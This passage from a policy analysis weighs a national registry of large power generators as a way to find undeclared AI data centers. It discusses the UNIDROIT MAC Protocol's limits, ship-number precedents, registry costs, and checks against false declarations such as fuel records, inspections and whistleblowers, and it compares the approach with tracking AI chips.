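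Lenders and lessors have a reason to register their claims. According to a paper published by UNIDROIT, the intergovernmental institute under which the treaty was negotiated, the registry exists to rank competing claims on the same aircraft or engine. A lender that fails to register can lose priority to one that does. But the registry does not show where an engine is or who is using it, and an engine bought with cash may have no entry.

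The owner of a generator gains nothing comparable by informing a regulator, so a generator registry would need its own incentive. A state could require a registry number for an air permit or a new gas connection. The gas requirement would be more useful for islanded sites, because most of them need a pipeline even though they have no power line.

The MAC Protocol, a newer protocol to the same treaty, covers mining, agricultural and construction equipment. It is not yet in force because it needs five member states and a working registry, according to UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Protocol on Matters specific to Mining, Agricultural* (2026). On June 4, 2026 it had two members, Paraguay and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which joined that day, as UNIDROIT's *MAC Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2026) records. The United States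 and the European Union have signed but not ratified it. In March 2022, UNIDROIT's preparatory commission asked for bids to run the registry, but it did not sign a contract with an operator until December 2025.

The protocol would not help with generators even if it were in force. It defines its scope by customs codes, and UNIDROIT's *The Harmonized System Codes Proposed for Inclusion in the MAC Protocol Annexes* (2019) lists the codes for gas turbines and general-purpose diesel engines as unsuitable because other industries commonly use this equipment. The protocol applies to every machine under a listed code, whatever its owner does with it, so the drafters tried to leave out general-purpose equipment. A monitor looking for AI sites would need that equipment covered, because it wants to learn what each generator is used for.

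Member states could change this in principle. Under UNIDROIT's *MAC Protocol*, any member can propose new codes once the protocol is in force, and the change passes unless at least a quarter of the members object. It takes effect a year later, and individual members can opt out. A separate protocol for generators is also possible, since the convention allows new protocols for equipment that is high-value, mobile and uniquely identifiable, according to UNIDROIT's *Process for States to Propose the Addition of Harmonized System Codes* (2018). A trailer-mounted turbine would meet all three conditions, but a heavy-duty turbine on a foundation probably wouldn't count as mobile.

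A treaty would take too long, however. Experts began evaluating codes for the MAC Protocol in 2013, and 13 years later it still lacked three of the five members it needed. UNIDROIT (2025) listed only two possible new protocols in its work program, one for ships and one for renewable energy equipment, both at low priority. A national rule is the only realistic way to record the turbines due at data centers in 2027 and 2028.

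Ship identification numbers are a better model for a generator's registry number. The International Maritime Organization's scheme gives a ship a seven-digit number that stays with the hull when the name, owner or flag changes. The number doesn't show what the ship is carrying or for whom, and the ship's position comes from a separate radio system that the crew can switch off. Some tankers evading sanctions have used the numbers of scrapped ships. A generator registry would face the same risk, so it would need prompt scrapping reports, and inspectors should compare the number on the frame with the serial numbers on the engine and electric generator.

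### Cost and false alarms

Companies would object to the cost of registering so many machines. If each of 50,000 engines took an hour to enter and an hour of staff time cost $100, the first census would cost about $5 million, less than half the price of the two used Solar turbines. Updates, software and inspectors would add to that. Rental companies already keep most of the information, so their extra work should be small. The form would be more of a nuisance for a hospital with two backup sets, but a threshold of 10 MW in total capacity per site would exempt most hospitals.

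The United States could also extend its federal generator survey to islanded plants and add serial numbers instead of building a new system. The survey would still be too slow to track mobile machines unless owners had to report moves as they happened.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because generators at oilfields run all day and move often, and some sites use more than 10 MW. The declared use would explain many of these alarms. A satellite image should usually resolve the rest, since a data center above 10 MW has large cooling equipment that a well site does not need. If the site total were set much lower, each alarm would take a visit to resolve, which is another reason not to do so.

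### False declarations

A developer could describe a data center as a factory, or declare 10 MW and install 130 MW. The best protection is to collect the same information from people who do not work for the developer. The dealer reports the sale, the rental company reports the move, and the workshop reports where it serviced the machine. A false declaration by the site operator will conflict with these reports unless the dealer, rental company and workshop all submit matching false ones.

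Fuel use provides a check that doesn't depend on any of those reports. At 38 percent efficiency and full output, a 130 MW plant burns about 27 million cubic feet of gas a day, compared with about 2 million for a 10 MW plant. The pipeline company measures that flow to bill its customer, so a regulator who could see the gas bills would notice the difference within a month.

Random inspections would add some deterrence. If inspectors visited a random tenth of registered sites each year, they would have a 41 percent chance of visiting a given site at least once in five years. That is too low to rely on alone, so most visits should go to sites where the reports conflict.

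Employees may also come forward. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but caution that the results depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Installing 87 engines involves drivers, electricians, gas fitters and service technicians from several companies, and few would have much reason to keep a developer's secret.

### States outside the scheme

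When a generator is exported, the exporter can report its destination to the national registry, but if the receiving state does not take part, nobody has to confirm that the machine arrived or report where it went next. The balance check would still work in the exporting country because reported exports can be subtracted, but a false export report could remove a generator from the registry while it stayed in the country. Customs officers would therefore need to match the serial number before the regulator closed the entry.

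If the main manufacturers' home countries took part, they could use production records to count the turbines sent to each state outside the scheme and estimate an upper limit on its imported capacity. They would know much less about small engines, because companies in many more countries make them. A determined state could also build its own generators or use its grid, which is another reason to rely on generator records mainly for domestic rules.

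### Whether it would be cheaper to track chips

Advanced chips are much easier to track than generators because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates AI chip packaging. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Generators come from dozens of manufacturers and an unknown number of packagers and workshops, and most will never power an AI chip.

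Chips are also direct evidence of AI computing, whereas a regulator who finds a registered generator still has to learn what it powers. If an international agreement can include only one registry, a chip registry is the better choice.

The comparison is closer for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A registry that began with new chips would not locate those. If each needed as much power as an H100, they would require about 1.3 GW, which 28 of the 48 MW turbines or about 870 of the 1.5 MW engines could supply. The grid could provide some or all of that power, so generator records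 could reveal only part of it.

Each site also has far fewer generators than chips. The example site has 100,000 chips, which its owner could move one server at a time, but only three turbines or 87 engines. The generators are large, stand outdoors and need fuel.

A generator registry would therefore be most useful as a second source, independent of chip records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size need roughly 13 to 130 MW, so a threshold of 10 MW in total capacity would cover every such site that generates its own power. Their operators would have a strong incentive not to register, but the rental companies and dealers that supplied the generators would still have to report.
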